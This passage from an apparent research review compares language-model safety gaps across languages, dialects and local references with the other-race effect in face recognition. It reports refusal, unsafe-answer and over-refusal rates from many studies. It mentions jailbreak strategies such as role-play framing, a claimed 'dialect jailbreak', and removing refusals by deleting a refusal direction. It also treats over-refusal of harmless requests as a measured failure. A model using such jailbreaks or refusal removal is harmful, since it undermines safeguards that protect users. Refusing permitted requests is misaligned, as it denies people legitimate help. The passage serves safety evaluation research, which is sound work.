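Anthropic reports that the proportion of features shared between languages was more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model. This is only one comparison, and it concerns general concepts in languages with plenty of text.

Behavioural evidence also supports this. On the European requests described above, Llama 3.1 8B gave unsafe answers to 18.5% in the lower-resource languages, compared with 4.4% for the 70-billion-parameter version. In the high-resource languages the rates were 2.0% and 1.6%, so nearly all the improvement was in the lower-resource languages. The two models were presumably trained on much the same text. If so, the gap between languages depends on model size as well as exposure, though better comprehension or more thorough safety training could also have narrowed it.

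The studies that found the least sharing used older models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Qwen2.5-14B complied with most harmful requests in three of the languages Ivanova tested. The newer Qwen3.5-27B gave far fewer unsafe answers even in Zulu, its worst language in the comparison by Neuwinger and colleagues. Different requests and scoring explain some of that difference, but a current large model may not have the same internal gaps as Qwen2.5.

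### Routing through a familiar language

A beginner in a foreign language does something close to routing an unfamiliar item through a familiar one, which has no counterpart in face recognition. She translates a sentence in her head before she judges it. Once she has the meaning, she can tell a dangerous request from an innocent one as well as she can in her own language. Her mistakes come from the translation and are mostly about details.

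A model that routes Swahili through concepts it learned mainly from English should make similar mistakes. It would nearly always recognize that a request is about a bomb, but it might miss the phrase that makes the request harmless. The results on look-alike requests fit both this explanation and ordinary crowding in a poorly learned space. The two explanations differ in how much exposure a model needs. If a language only has to connect with the shared concepts, a modest amount of text may be enough, and more should add little. Both models that Balani and Panda tested kept most of their ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones in Vietnamese and Hindi, which have far less text than English, but not in Telugu, Swahili and Amharic. Studies of faces don't show where between these two groups of languages the connection starts to fail.

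## Dialects and culturally specific requests

A request may be unfamiliar to a model because of its form, its content or both. Someone who writes in a dialect, or switches between two languages in one sentence, makes an ordinary request in an unusual form. A question in standard English about a militia in northern Nigeria is unusual only in its content. Most translated requests in earlier tests kept their English references, so only their form changed. A dialect changes the form less than a new language does, and a localized prompt changes the content as well, so dialects and localized prompts allow a finer test of the exposure account.

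### Accents and recognising voices

People can find it harder to recognise voices in an unfamiliar accent, even when they understand every word, but the evidence for this other-accent effect is mixed. *Talker and accent familiarity yield advantages for voice identity perception* (Njie, Lavan and McGettigan, 2022) describes one study in which listeners picked a voice out of a line-up more accurately when the speaker shared their accent, and another that found no such advantage with American and Australian accents.

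Their own experiment resembled the face-sorting task described earlier. They gave 126 people 30 short clips of two characters from *Derry Girls*, a television comedy set in Northern Ireland. The listeners sorted the clips into piles, one for each speaker, without knowing how many speakers there were. The table gives the median share of clip pairs that listeners put in the same pile.

| Listeners | Two clips of the same speaker | Clips of different speakers |
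|---|---|---|
| Northern Irish, had watched the show | 82% | 1% |
| English, had watched the show | 50% | 16% |
| Northern Irish, had not watched it | 34% | 11% |
| English, had not watched it | 23% | 16% |

Knowing the accent made a reliable difference only among people who had watched the show. With about 30 people in each group, the test could easily have missed a smaller advantage among people who hadn't. Knowing the characters generally helped more than knowing the accent, just as knowing a face helps far more than sharing the person's race.

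A familiar accent may help listeners recognise voices even in a language they barely know. Xiong, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Dual learning systems in talker identification*, trained 79 Mandarin speakers, only about half of whom reported knowing English, to recognise men's voices. The listeners learned the voices of four men speaking Mandarin, four speaking English with a Mandarin accent and four native English speakers. The study's estimates imply that a typical listener given full feedback in training then identified the speaker of about 88% of new sentences in Mandarin, 83% in Mandarin-accented English and 68% in native English, compared with 25% by guessing. But each condition used different men, and no native English speakers took the test, so the Mandarin-accented voices may just have been easier to tell apart.

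Written dialects have no audible accent, but they have their own spelling, grammar and vocabulary. The exposure account predicts that a text model will separate harmful from harmless requests less well in a dialect that is rare in its training text, though the loss should be smaller than in a distant language.

### Safety filters and dialect

African American English is the most studied dialect in this context. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) cites an estimate that it makes up between 0.007% and 0.18% of the documents in major pretraining datasets. Automatic quality and toxicity filters contribute to the shortage by removing a disproportionate amount of text written in the dialect.

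In 2019, Maarten Sap and colleagues reported that people had labelled posts in African American English as toxic more often than other posts, and that systems trained on those labels did the same. In 2024, Valentin Hofmann and colleagues reported that models described African Americans fairly positively when a prompt mentioned race, but made negative judgments when only the dialect suggested it. The gap was especially large in newer models trained with human feedback. Neither paper measured refusals, and Sap's result may not reflect a lack of exposure, since a system could be trained on many posts in a dialect and still learn the wrong labels for them.

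*Not Safe for All* (Kim, Choi and Kim, 2026) tested filters that screen requests to image generators. It used GPT-5.4 to rewrite each of 2,216 harmful and 2,400 harmless prompts from standard American English into five dialects. The table shows how often one open filter, NSFW-T, flagged the prompts as harmful. The last two columns give d′ and c, calculated with flags in place of refusals.

| Variety of English | Harmful prompts flagged | Harmless prompts flagged | d′ | c |
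|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard American | 71.6% | 15.6% | 1.58 | 0.22 |
| African American | 88.1% | 32.4% | 1.64 | −0.36 |
| Chicano | 76.1% | 43.8% | 0.87 | −0.28 |
| Singaporean | 74.1% | 21.3% | 1.44 | 0.08 |
| Indian | 69.4% | 15.7% | 1.51 | 0.25 |
| Jamaican | 73.2% | 8.0% | 2.02 | 0.39 |

In African American English, NSFW-T flagged far more prompts, both harmful and harmless, but told the two apart as well as it did in standard English. Only its criterion changed. A second filter, LatentGuard, showed the same pattern, with a d′ of 1.45 in standard English and 1.46 in African American English, while c fell from 1.05 to 0.67. Speakers of the dialect are still worse off, because NSFW-T blocks twice as many of their harmless requests, but the exposure account predicts a reduced ability to tell harmful from harmless prompts, which neither filter showed.

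Chicano English does show a large loss with NSFW-T, but LatentGuard discriminated better in Chicano English than in standard English (1.79), so the loss depends on the filter as well as the dialect. OpenAI's moderation system made the opposite kind of error, missing most harmful prompts. It flagged 30.0% of them in standard English and 26.9% in African American English, and almost none of the harmless prompts in any dialect. It also flagged fewer harmful prompts in Bavarian (24.1%) than in standard German (31.9%).

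Odd-looking text alone doesn't seem to trigger NSFW-T. Kim and colleagues added typing errors to each standard prompt until it differed from the original as much as its dialect version did, according to a numerical measure of similarity. The share of harmless prompts flagged changed by less than half a percentage point with typing errors, compared with 17 points with African American English and 28 with Chicano English. The filter has probably learned to associate particular words and spellings with toxic text, as the systems in Sap's study had.

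Kim and colleagues also trained new filters on about 4,150 prompts each, varying only the share written in dialect. For filters trained only on standard English, the rate of false flags in a dialect differed from the rate in standard English by 11.5 points on average. The difference fell to 5.2 points when dialects made up 0.5% of the prompts, and to only 0.1 points when they made up 1%, or roughly 40 prompts across five dialects.

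Missing exposure can therefore cause false flags, and very little exposure may be enough to prevent them. But this task was easy because the harmless prompts came from photo captions and the harmful ones from a collection of risky prompts, so a filter could largely separate them by style. GPT-5.4 also wrote all the dialect versions, so 40 examples may have been enough for a filter to learn how GPT-5.4 imitates a dialect rather than how people write it.

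### Refusals by dialect

There is little evidence on whether chat models themselves refuse more or less often depending on the user's dialect. Haq and Saldías gave 2,219 text fragments from Wikipedia to two models, Google's Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-VL 8B, and asked for a one-sentence response to each. They wrote the instruction in standard English, African American English or Singaporean English. In other versions, they kept standard English and added a short biography that gave the user's race or nationality. Qwen3-VL 8B never refused.

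The paper describes a "dialect jailbreak" that cuts refusals to near zero, but its counts don't support this for African American English. Gemma evaded the task 116 times when the instruction was in that dialect and 95 times when it was in standard English with no biography. The big difference was between prompts with and without a biography. Gemma evaded the task 630 times when the user said he was a Black man. Most of these evasions were replies such as a request for the full prompt, and only 38 of all 1,743 failures were explicit refusals. Gemma evaded the task only 16 times with Singaporean English, but the study used one wording of the instruction for each dialect, so the wording could be the cause.

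*Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) also found little difference in refusal rates. Llama 3.1 8B refused 42% of prompts in African American English and 39% in standard English, and two other models refused almost no prompts in either dialect.

Neuwinger and colleagues provide a better comparison, although they weren't studying dialects. Their second test set includes harmful and harmless requests in both German and Swiss German. For the d′ values in the table, every reply that wasn't unsafe is again counted as a refusal.

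| Model | Unsafe: German | Unsafe: Swiss German | Over-refusal: German | Over-refusal: Swiss German | d′: German | d′: Swiss German |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.1% | 0.4% | 16.9% | 21.1% | 4.05 | 3.46 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 3.4% | 3.6% | 5.0% | 6.1% | 3.47 | 3.35 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 4.8% | 2.9% | 5.4% | 12.2% | 3.27 | 3.06 |
| Apertus-70B | 15.8% | 13.7% | 2.0% | 7.7% | 3.06 | 2.52 |
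| Olmo-3.1-32B | 8.0% | 8.7% | 7.0% | 12.9% | 2.88 | 2.49 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.4% | 0.8% | 46.1% | 36.8% | 2.75 | 2.75 |
| Apertus-8B | 10.8% | 11.1% | 7.5% | 14.9% | 2.68 | 2.26 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 2.2% | 2.4% | 33.3% | 29.7% | 2.45 | 2.51 |

Six of the eight models were worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones in Swiss German, and the other two did about equally well in both. This fits the exposure account. Most of the loss came from refusals of harmless requests, so a test that counted only unsafe answers would have detected almost none of it.

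The requests themselves could explain part of it. A model translated them and chose the harmless terms separately for each variety, so some "harmless" requests may look more harmful in Swiss German. The dialect also has no standard spelling, so the model's version may differ from what Swiss people type.

None of these studies covers sentences that mix languages, although many bilingual people write that way. The exposure account makes no clear prediction about them, because a sentence that alternates between English and Hindi contains many words that are common in the model's training data, but such sentences are probably rare there and even rarer in safety training. A fair test would compare each mixed sentence with all-English and all-Hindi versions, using both harmful and harmless requests.

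### Requests with local references

Unfamiliar content should cause a more specific problem. A model may know the language well and still miss the harmful meaning of a local name.

Neuwinger and colleagues tested local references on a large scale. For nearly every language, they had a model write a "cultural card" listing local organisations, events, public figures and sensitive subjects. They filled their templates with these references and used other models to check that each one suited its sentence. Native or fluent speakers rated the prompts 4.46 out of 5 for cultural fit.

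Five of seven models gave significantly fewer unsafe answers to the localized requests than to the translated ones on the first test set, and six of seven did on the second. Apertus-70B's rate of unsafe answers fell the most, from 13.1% to 5.9% on the first set. Apertus-8B's rate rose on that set, from 10.1% to 12.4%. If local references were unfamiliar to the models, most of the rates should have risen. Perhaps the name of a notorious local group is a stronger warning sign than a general term such as "an extremist group".

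The wording could also have affected the results, because the model that inserted the references could rephrase the rest of the request. When the researchers kept the rest of the wording fixed in twelve languages, local references had little effect on how often the models gave unsafe answers. Apertus-8B gave unsafe answers to 11.2% of requests with general terms and 13.1% with local ones. For Olmo, the figures were 14.0% and 13.3%.

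The local and general terms often led to unsafe answers on different requests, though. Out of every 100 requests that failed with at least one kind of term, about 40 to 45 failed with both, and roughly 25 failed only with the local term. Neuwinger and colleagues conclude that translation alone can't reveal these failures. That may be too strong, because models also answer differently when one general term replaces another. A second set of general terms might have revealed nearly as many new failures, so researchers would need that comparison to know how many of the 25 depend on local content.

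A more serious obstacle to treating this as a test of exposure is that Gemma 4 wrote the cards, so they list groups and events that were already in a model's training data. The exposure account makes its strongest prediction about names that appear rarely or never in training data, and people would have to supply those. In Oppong and colleagues' study, native speakers localized the requests, and the internal refusal signal changed little.

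Several teams have built benchmarks around local harms in Indonesia, Southeast Asia and Africa. *TukaBench* (2026), which covers English and African languages, also includes harmless requests. Models often refused close to half of these, with no clear difference between English and the African languages. They refused harmful requests less often in languages with fewer resources, where unsafe and off-target answers together were more common. Refusing fewer harmful requests and about as many harmless ones would mean a lower d′. But models also gave more off-target answers to harmless requests in the African languages, so poor comprehension probably explains a good part of the drop.

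### The group that a request targets

Two requests in the same language can differ only in whom they attack. In *Safety Is Not Universal*, Brito, Rios and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on MiJaBench, a set of 43,961 English and Portuguese requests for hateful text about 16 minority groups. Each request combines a hateful statement, a story setting and a jailbreak strategy, such as asking the model to play a character.

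GPT-4o mini gave safe answers to about 54% of the English requests that attacked Black people, but to 12% of those that attacked people with mental disabilities. Across all the models, the rate of safe answers was 12 points above average for Black people and 8 points below average for people with disabilities. The groups ranked similarly in Portuguese, but the differences were much smaller.

In the paper's opening example, the model refuses a request about Black people but complies when only the group is changed, to people with physical disabilities. The full benchmark is less tightly controlled because it starts from a different set of about 2,000 hateful statements for each group, and those about disability may be milder or less obvious than those about race. Putting different groups into the same statements would remove this doubt, although some stereotypes make sense for only one group.

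The amount of text about a group doesn't explain the order well. Women are surely mentioned often in English text, yet models protected them slightly less than average. Brito and colleagues suggest that safety training has concentrated on groups that feature heavily in American public debate. That would be a difference in safety exposure, and it would explain why the same models protected Mexicans better than Chinese people from similar kinds of hatred.

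A training experiment suggests that a model can become safer on requests about a group without training examples about that group. Brito and colleagues trained a small Llama model to prefer refusals, leaving out all the requests about Native Americans. Its rate of safe answers to those requests still rose from 32% to 73%. But the benchmark has no harmless requests, so the model may have learned to refuse anything that resembles the benchmark's elaborate prompts.

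Naming a group can also make a model refuse when it shouldn't. *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tested GPT-5.2 on neutral prompts about social groups in English and Swahili. It refused 169 in English, most of them about race or ethnicity, and none in Swahili. Google's Gemini refused none in either language. So GPT-5.2 made more mistakes in the language it had presumably seen far more of. English safety training may have taught it to react to certain words, which would also explain Gemma's reaction to the biography of a Black user. Since the study had no harmful prompts, we can't tell whether GPT-5.2 was worse at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones in English or was just more likely to refuse in general.

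### When communities disagree about harm

Each photograph in a face test shows one particular person, so every answer is either right or wrong, but there is no such standard for judging harm. Thai law punishes insults to the king with years in prison, while British comedians mock their king on television. A model that writes a rude joke about the king in both Thai and English may have understood both requests perfectly and applied British norms to each. More exposure to Thai wouldn't necessarily change that, because the model would still need a rule about whose norms to follow.

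Other apparent disagreements over norms are actually differences in knowledge. Brito and colleagues point out that an American racial slur involving watermelons isn't offensive when translated into Portuguese. A Brazilian who learned what the slur means to Americans would probably agree that the English version was racist. A model that misses the insult lacks cultural knowledge, and the comparison with unfamiliar faces works best in cases like this.

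Disagreement also affects the measurement of d′. Suppose a model follows the judgments of American raters exactly, and raters in another country disagree with one in ten of the "harmful" labels and one in ten of the "harmless" ones. Scored against the second country's labels, the model refuses 90% of harmful requests and 10% of harmless ones, so its d′ is only 2.56. It would appear to discriminate poorly there, although all of its errors come from disagreement between the two groups of raters.

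Brito and colleagues asked annotators whether the model had produced the hateful content requested, rather than whether its answer was offensive, because opinions on offensiveness vary by culture and region. *AfriGuard* (2026), a collection of safety data in ten African languages, reports how much annotators agreed on which items were safe. One example is a request for a speech making unsubstantiated allegations of foreign-backed coups. A government and its opponents may well disagree about which allegations are unsubstantiated.

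However, people everywhere object to many of the same harms, such as fraud, poisoning and the sexual abuse of children, and safety tests contain many requests involving them. Researchers could ask raters from each community to label every request, then keep only the requests on which nearly all raters agree. Any remaining safety gap between languages would be hard to attribute to differences in norms.

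Existing results suggest that a gap would remain. In Neuwinger and colleagues' second test set, nearly every model gave unsafe answers most often to requests about crimes. Rates were among the lowest for sexually explicit content, on which norms vary more. Olmo gave unsafe answers to 19.1% of the translated requests about crimes, compared with 4.1% of all the English versions. Crimes made up 188 of the 500 original requests, so even if every unsafe English answer had concerned a crime, the English rate for crimes would have been only about 11%. Disagreement about whether crimes such as fraud are harmful could not explain this difference, though part of it could arise because Olmo may have trained on some of the English originals.

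## Whether later training makes up for missing exposure

If a finished model gives too many unsafe answers in Ukrainian, its developer will usually train it further rather than start again with more Ukrainian text, because further training costs much less. Adults who grew up seeing few faces from another group must also rely on later experience, but living among more people from that group seems to do little to improve their recognition of those faces.

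### Contact before and after the age of 12

Contact explains very little of the variation in the other-race effect. McKone, Wan and colleagues suggested in *A critical period for faces* (2019) that this is because researchers hadn't asked at what age people had the contact. They tested 373 people at Australian universities on faces from their own and another group, with hair and clothing hidden. Participants also reported their contact with classmates, friends and neighbours from each group during primary school, secondary school and adulthood. Three samples compared Asian and White faces, and a fourth compared northern and southern European ones.

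If contact matters, the effect should be smaller for people who have more contact with the other group and larger for people who have more contact with their own. The table shows how many correlations went in these directions. The last column gives the probability of a pattern at least this strong if contact made no difference.

| Age at contact | In the predicted direction | Significant | Probability by chance |
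|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 12 | 20 of 20 | 13 | less than .000001 |
| 12 to 18 | 13 of 16 | 0 | .063 |
| Adult | 19 of 29 | 1 | .119 |

People who had enough other-race contact in primary school showed no other-race effect. Among Asian students who had come to Australia as adults, those who had been there longer were no better at recognizing other-race faces, although their stays ranged from one month to five years.

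Those stays still averaged only 16 months, or about 6% of a 21-year-old's life. If every year of experience counted equally, the benefit would be small and easy to miss. But secondary school lasts almost as long as primary school, and its correlations were much weaker, so age probably does matter. The age at which contact stops helping is less clear, since teenage contact may still have a small effect.

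The childhood result also comes from only three of the four samples, because the students raised in Asia had met almost no White people at school. McKone and colleagues argue that childhood contact is the cause, since an adult's skill with faces can't change who was in their class at age eight. That rules out reverse causation, but families who choose mixed schools may differ in other ways that affect this skill.

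### Children adopted into another country

Adoption abroad almost completely changes the faces a child sees. In *Reversibility of the other-race effect in face recognition during childhood*, Sangrigoli, Pallier and colleagues (2005) tested the Korean-born adoptees mentioned earlier, who had joined White European families between the ages of three and nine. The adoptees recognized White faces better than Asian faces, by as much as French participants did, while the Korean comparison group did better with Asian faces.

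De Heering, de Liedekerke and colleagues (2010), in *The role of experience during childhood in shaping the other-race effect*, point out weaknesses in that study. It had only 12 people per group, and the photographs showed hair. Everyone scored above 92%, so the gap between the two kinds of face was only about two percentage points.

A harder test involved 23 children from China and Vietnam, adopted by Belgian families before about age two. At ages 6 to 14, they recognised 70% of White faces and 67% of Asian faces, a difference that could easily be chance. White Belgian children scored 73% and 66%. The adopted children had lost the usual advantage with faces of their own race but had not clearly gained an advantage with White faces. Neither their age at adoption nor their time in Belgium made a measurable difference, though 23 children are too few to rule out an effect.

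The Korean adoptees had lived with White faces for 23 years on average, much longer than the children in Belgium. This may be why only the adoptees showed a reversal. If so, part of the change probably came after age 12, which would be hard to reconcile with a window that closes at that age. This explanation remains a guess because the two studies used such different tests.

### Why adult training can work when adult contact doesn't

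Training can improve adults' recognition of other-race faces, as Lebrecht, Pierce and colleagues (2009) showed in the five-session experiment described earlier (*Perceptual Other-Race Training Reduces Implicit Racial Bias*). A comparison group saw the same African American faces equally often but only sorted them by whether they were African American, and did not improve. Sanchez and colleagues found much the same with invented races, so recognition must depend on more than the number of faces a person sees.

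A little practice in infancy can also prevent the loss. In *Perceptual Training Prevents the Emergence of the Other Race Effect during Infancy*, White babies looked at picture books of six Chinese faces between the ages of six and nine months. At nine months they could still tell new Chinese faces apart, which babies without this practice usually can't. One possible explanation, described in *The Development of Attentional Biases for Faces in Infancy*, is that babies learn to attend to the features that identify the individuals they meet.

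Adult contact seems to fail even when it requires people to tell individuals apart. Friends have to recognise each other, yet McKone and colleagues found that contact with friends helped no more than living near people from the other group. This may be because adults can recognise a friend by hair, voice, clothes or where they are sitting. They also need to recognise only a few people, and they don't find out about most of their mistakes. Laboratory training removes the other cues and corrects every error. McKone and colleagues cite training of this kind that produced some improvement over several thousand trials.

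If this explanation is right, everyday adult experience should help when it is demanding enough. The White basketball fans mentioned earlier fit this prediction. So do preschool teachers, who have to tell many children apart and don't show the usual adult disadvantage in recognizing children's faces.

Meeting several people of another race may matter more than getting to know one. In *Individuating multiple (not one) persons reduces implicit racial bias*, Chinese children aged four to six exercised with either one Black instructor or four, and learned their names. Only the children with four instructors showed less implicit bias afterwards. The experiment measured bias, so it is only indirect evidence about recognition.

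For a language model, pretraining on Zulu text is closer to everyday contact. Safety training is closer to the laboratory exercise, because its examples separate what the model should refuse from what it should answer. The human results therefore give some reason to expect that safety training can help even when it comes late, if it includes harmless requests as well as harmful ones.

### When a language model meets its second language

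*Do Self-Supervised Speech Models Exhibit the Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition?* (2025) describes three ways critical periods for language could show up. People who get no first language in childhood never fully master one. A second language becomes harder to learn with age. Children who stop hearing their first language are much more likely to lose it than adults who stop hearing theirs.

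Learning itself could make a model rigid, even though a model has no biological clock. Some researchers have argued that human critical periods arise because a network that has learned one thing well changes less with each new example. Constantinescu, Pimentel and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition through Neural Language Models*, tested this by training small models from scratch on two languages, with about 600 million tokens of each, and changing only the order. In the main experiment, the first language was German or Finnish and the second was English. To measure forgetting, they reversed the order.

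| Order of training | Closest human case | Second language | First language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both mixed from the start | bilingual from birth | slightly worse than with late exposure | as good as the second |
| First language, then only the second | emigrant who stops using the first | as good or slightly better | almost all lost |
| First language, then both | late learner who keeps using the first | better or worse, depending on the type of model | kept |
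| First language, then only the second, with limits on change | late learner with a less adaptable brain | much worse | partly kept |

Unlike adult humans, the ordinary models learned a second language no worse when exposure came late, and they quickly lost the first. Training on the first language for 48 passes through the text instead of six didn't prevent the loss. In losing their first language, the models resemble young adoptees more than adult emigrants. Constantinescu and colleagues cite a study of Korean-born adoptees in France who no longer recognised Korean, though some had lived in Korea for eight years.

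Both human patterns appeared only in the last row of the table, where the researchers added a penalty to the second stage of training:

loss = error on the second language + λ × penalty for changing what the first language relied on

A larger λ protects the first language but makes the second harder to learn. The experiment disproves the claim that every successful learner must go through a critical period. It doesn't show that the human critical period is innate, since people differ from these models in many other ways.

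*Perception Point* (2021) reports critical periods in networks that learned to read English and Mandarin speech from lip movements. In that paper, a critical period is the stage of training when accuracy rises fastest, which comes later when the network gets less data. Faster learning at that stage does not mean the network can no longer learn afterwards.

The results are encouraging for a developer who wants to add a language late, but the second language had as much text as the first, and hardly any low-resource language has that much. The models also had no safety training, and the experiment measured only word prediction and grammar.

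For safety, forgetting may matter more than the lack of a critical period. A model that starts learning Zulu could lose some of the refusals it learned in English, much as training on new languages made safe models less safe in Upadhayay and Behzadan's work. Continued exposure to the old material prevented forgetting in these small models, so the obvious precaution is to mix it in with the new.

### Refusal training in one language

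An early study, *The Language Barrier* (2024), found that training on translated data made models safer in high-resource languages but helped little in low-resource ones. It attributed the difference to pretraining.

Later results are better. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* introduced RefusEU, a set of harmful requests in 12 European languages, each paired with a refusal and a harmful answer. The researchers took two Llama 3.1 models whose refusals other developers had removed by deleting the refusal direction, and trained them with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method for learning from such pairs. The table gives average unsafe-answer rates. "Lower-resource" means Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian, all of which have far more text available than Yoruba.

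| Training data | Examples | 8B, high-resource | 8B, lower-resource | 70B, high-resource | 70B, lower-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (refusals removed) | 0 | 59.8% | 59.0% | 67.2% | 68.7% |
| English only | 2,889 | 1.8% | 3.3% | 1.2% | 9.1% |
| Six high-resource languages | 17,334 | 2.6% | 3.9% | 0.6% | 5.2% |
| All but English | 31,779 | 1.4% | 2.9% | 1.2% | 2.9% |
| All 12 languages | 34,668 | 1.1% | 6.0% | 0.2% | 0.8% |

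The paper concludes that English-only training is not enough, and the larger model's results support this. After English-only training, it still gave unsafe answers to 19.8% of requests in Slovenian and 13.5% in Slovak. But the smaller model's average rate of unsafe answers across all 12 languages was lower after English-only training (2.5%) than after training on a balanced mixture of all 12 (3.5%), although the paper's text calls the balanced mixture best for both models. The balanced mixture also had 12 times as many examples, which could explain part of the difference even for the larger model.

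The English examples alone cut the smaller model's rate from 59% to about 3% in six languages that the training didn't include. The researchers also trained the smaller model on each language separately, and some of those results appear below.

| Trained on | Unsafe in English | Unsafe in Polish | Unsafe in Lithuanian | Unsafe in Latvian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.9% | 2.0% | 3.4% | 6.2% |
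| French | 1.1% | 2.3% | 6.1% | 7.3% |
| Polish | 12.0% | 3.4% | 14.7% | 19.6% |
| Lithuanian | 26.6% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 13.8% |
| Latvian | 35.0% | 33.0% | 18.0% | 8.1% |

In seven of the 11 other languages, including Latvian and Lithuanian, training in English made the model safer than training in the language itself. English examples also worked better in Latvian than examples in Lithuanian, its closest living relative. If each language needed its own safety exposure, the model would always be safest in a language after training in that language.

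The benefit also transfers much more easily from English to Latvian than from Latvian to English. Ivanova found a similar imbalance inside Qwen. Deleting the English refusal direction removed refusals in every language tested, while deleting the Bashkir or Tajik direction had no measurable effect, even in those two languages. A plausible explanation is that refusal depends on concepts the model learned mostly from well-covered languages, and English examples reach those concepts most directly.

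There are two reasons for caution. First, these models had already learned to refuse, so a few thousand examples may have restored earlier behavior, which is easier than teaching new behavior. Second, every preferred answer in the training data was a refusal. The tests of general knowledge show that the models could still answer ordinary questions, but not whether they could still distinguish harmless requests that look dangerous from dangerous ones.

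English-only training also made the smaller model less likely to answer in the user's language. The share of such replies fell by nearly 40 percentage points for German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian. A refusal in the wrong language is still safe, but it doesn't explain anything to a user who can't read it.

### A model as its own teacher

Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation*, use a model's existing abilities in English to train it in other languages, without anyone having to write example answers. They run two copies of the model, a student and a teacher. The student is given only a request in, say, Bengali. The teacher is also given the English version and an instruction to reason in English and then answer in Bengali. Training moves the student's probability for each next token towards the teacher's, with extra weight on tokens where the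 teacher's prediction is confident and the student's differs.

The training requests were in English, Chinese, Arabic and Bengali, and the tests covered ten languages. The table shows failure rates for the version in which the student writes the practice answers, tested on the 315 requests that Deng and colleagues collected. A failure is an unsafe or unusable answer.

| Language | In the training data | Llama 3 8B, before | Llama 3 8B, after | Qwen3 8B, before | Qwen3 8B, after |
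|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bengali | yes | 14.0% | 2.2% | 22.2% | 3.8% |
| Korean | no | 17.5% | 1.3% | 13.3% | 2.2% |
| Javanese | no | 39.4% | 5.1% | 19.7% | 16.8% |
| Swahili | no | 69.5% | 4.1% | 94.9% | 67.6% |

Llama improved about as much in languages outside the training data as in Bengali. Qwen's failure rate in Swahili stayed very high, mostly because its replies were unusable rather than unsafe. In a second version of the method, in which the teacher writes the practice answers, Qwen failed on 63.8% of Swahili requests, with 6.7% of replies unsafe and 57.1% unusable. Qwen reasoned safely in English but then couldn't write the answer in Swahili. More safety training won't fix that, because Qwen lacks exposure to Swahili text.

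The method can work with a language other than English. When Qin and colleagues gave Qwen's teacher requests and instructions in Chinese, the average failure rate over the ten languages fell from 21.7% before training to 11.8%, compared with 10.0% when they used English. The method needs a language in which the model is already safe, and that can be Chinese for a model trained on a lot of Chinese text.

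Llama's starting average of 41% in Bengali, Swahili and Javanese is somewhat doubtful, because Neuwinger and colleagues gave the same requests to the slightly newer Llama 3.1 8B and counted 4.3% of its answers as unsafe. The newer version may be safer, but much of the difference could also come from counting unusable replies as failures and using a different judge. The main tests also cover only harmful requests and general ability, so they don't show whether the models got better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

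The benefit to other languages also varies between models. *Who Bridges Safety?* tested two models after training them on high-resource languages alone. On one multilingual set of harmful requests, Gemma 2 9B gave unsafe answers to 1.2% of the requests and Qwen3 8B to 5.9%. Qwen3's rate was 23.4% on the set by Deng and colleagues.

### Better discrimination or a stricter threshold

Neuwinger and colleagues tested both harmful and harmless requests before and after training, so it is possible to calculate d′ and c. Their safety data covers 44 languages and contains refusals of harmful requests and helpful answers to harmless requests built from the same templates. They mixed this data with ordinary instructions, which made up almost three-quarters of the training signal. They then ran a round of DPO on the partly trained model's own answers.

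The table shows four models before and after the whole procedure, tested on translations of the 200 HarmBench requests. As before, the calculation of d′ and c counts every reply that wasn't unsafe as a refusal. The last column is the score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems in English.

| Model | Unsafe (%) | Over-refusal (%) | d′ | c | Mathematics (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.9 → 2.0 | 4.5 → 5.3 | 2.69 → 3.67 | 0.35 → −0.22 | 84.0 → 68.5 |
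| Apertus-8B | 10.3 → 1.4 | 10.3 → 6.3 | 2.53 → 3.73 | 0.00 → −0.33 | 63.3 → 51.4 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 2.3 → 1.3 | 23.2 → 6.0 | 2.73 → 3.78 | −0.63 → −0.34 | 80.2 → 72.4 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 21.5 → 2.9 | 2.7 → 19.8 | 2.72 → 2.74 | 0.57 → −0.52 | 83.0 → 76.2 |

Llama and the two Apertus models became much better at separating harmful from harmless requests. Apertus-v1.5 already gave few unsafe answers, so most of its improvement came from refusing fewer harmless requests. Olmo's unsafe-answer rate fell the most, which would rank it first of the four on that measure alone, but its ability to separate the two kinds of request (d′) barely changed. It had become more cautious and now refused about a fifth of the harmless requests.

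Olmo did improve on a second test set, where its d′ rose from 2.90 to 3.50. Those requests come from the same collection as the training data, though none of them appeared in training, so they are an easier test of what it learned. For this set the results also separate English from the average of the other languages:

| Olmo-3-7B | Unsafe | Over-refusal | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, before | 2.2% | 12.9% | 3.15 | −0.44 |
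| Other languages, before | 15.1% | 3.1% | 2.90 | 0.42 |
| English, after | 0.1% | 8.9% | 4.44 | −0.87 |
| Other languages, after | 0.8% | 13.7% | 3.50 | −0.66 |

Before the extra training, Olmo gave nearly seven times as many unsafe answers outside English as in English. Most of this gap comes from a difference in criterion rather than from poor discrimination, which is how the exposure account would explain it. Olmo refused far more readily in English, even when the request was harmless. Discrimination may not have differed between English and the other languages, because the margin of error on the English over-refusal rate allows d′ in English to be anywhere between about 2.9 and 3.5. The larger Olmo tested earlier seemed to discriminate better in English, but that estimate was made without an English over-refusal rate.

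After training, the gap in unsafe answers had almost closed, while the gap in d′ had apparently grown. That growth is uncertain because the English rate of 0.1% is based on only a handful of answers, and d′ is very sensitive to such small rates. The disputed "harmless" labels could also make d′ look too low in languages other than English.

The same method produced both the training and the test templates, so the other three models' gains may partly reflect practice with this kind of request. On OR-Bench, the independent English test of over-refusal, Llama's refusals rose from 4.6% to 24.8%. About a fifth of the OR-Bench requests seem to actually be harmful, so a refusal rate near 20% could be right if Llama refused the harmful ones. The total doesn't show which requests it refused.

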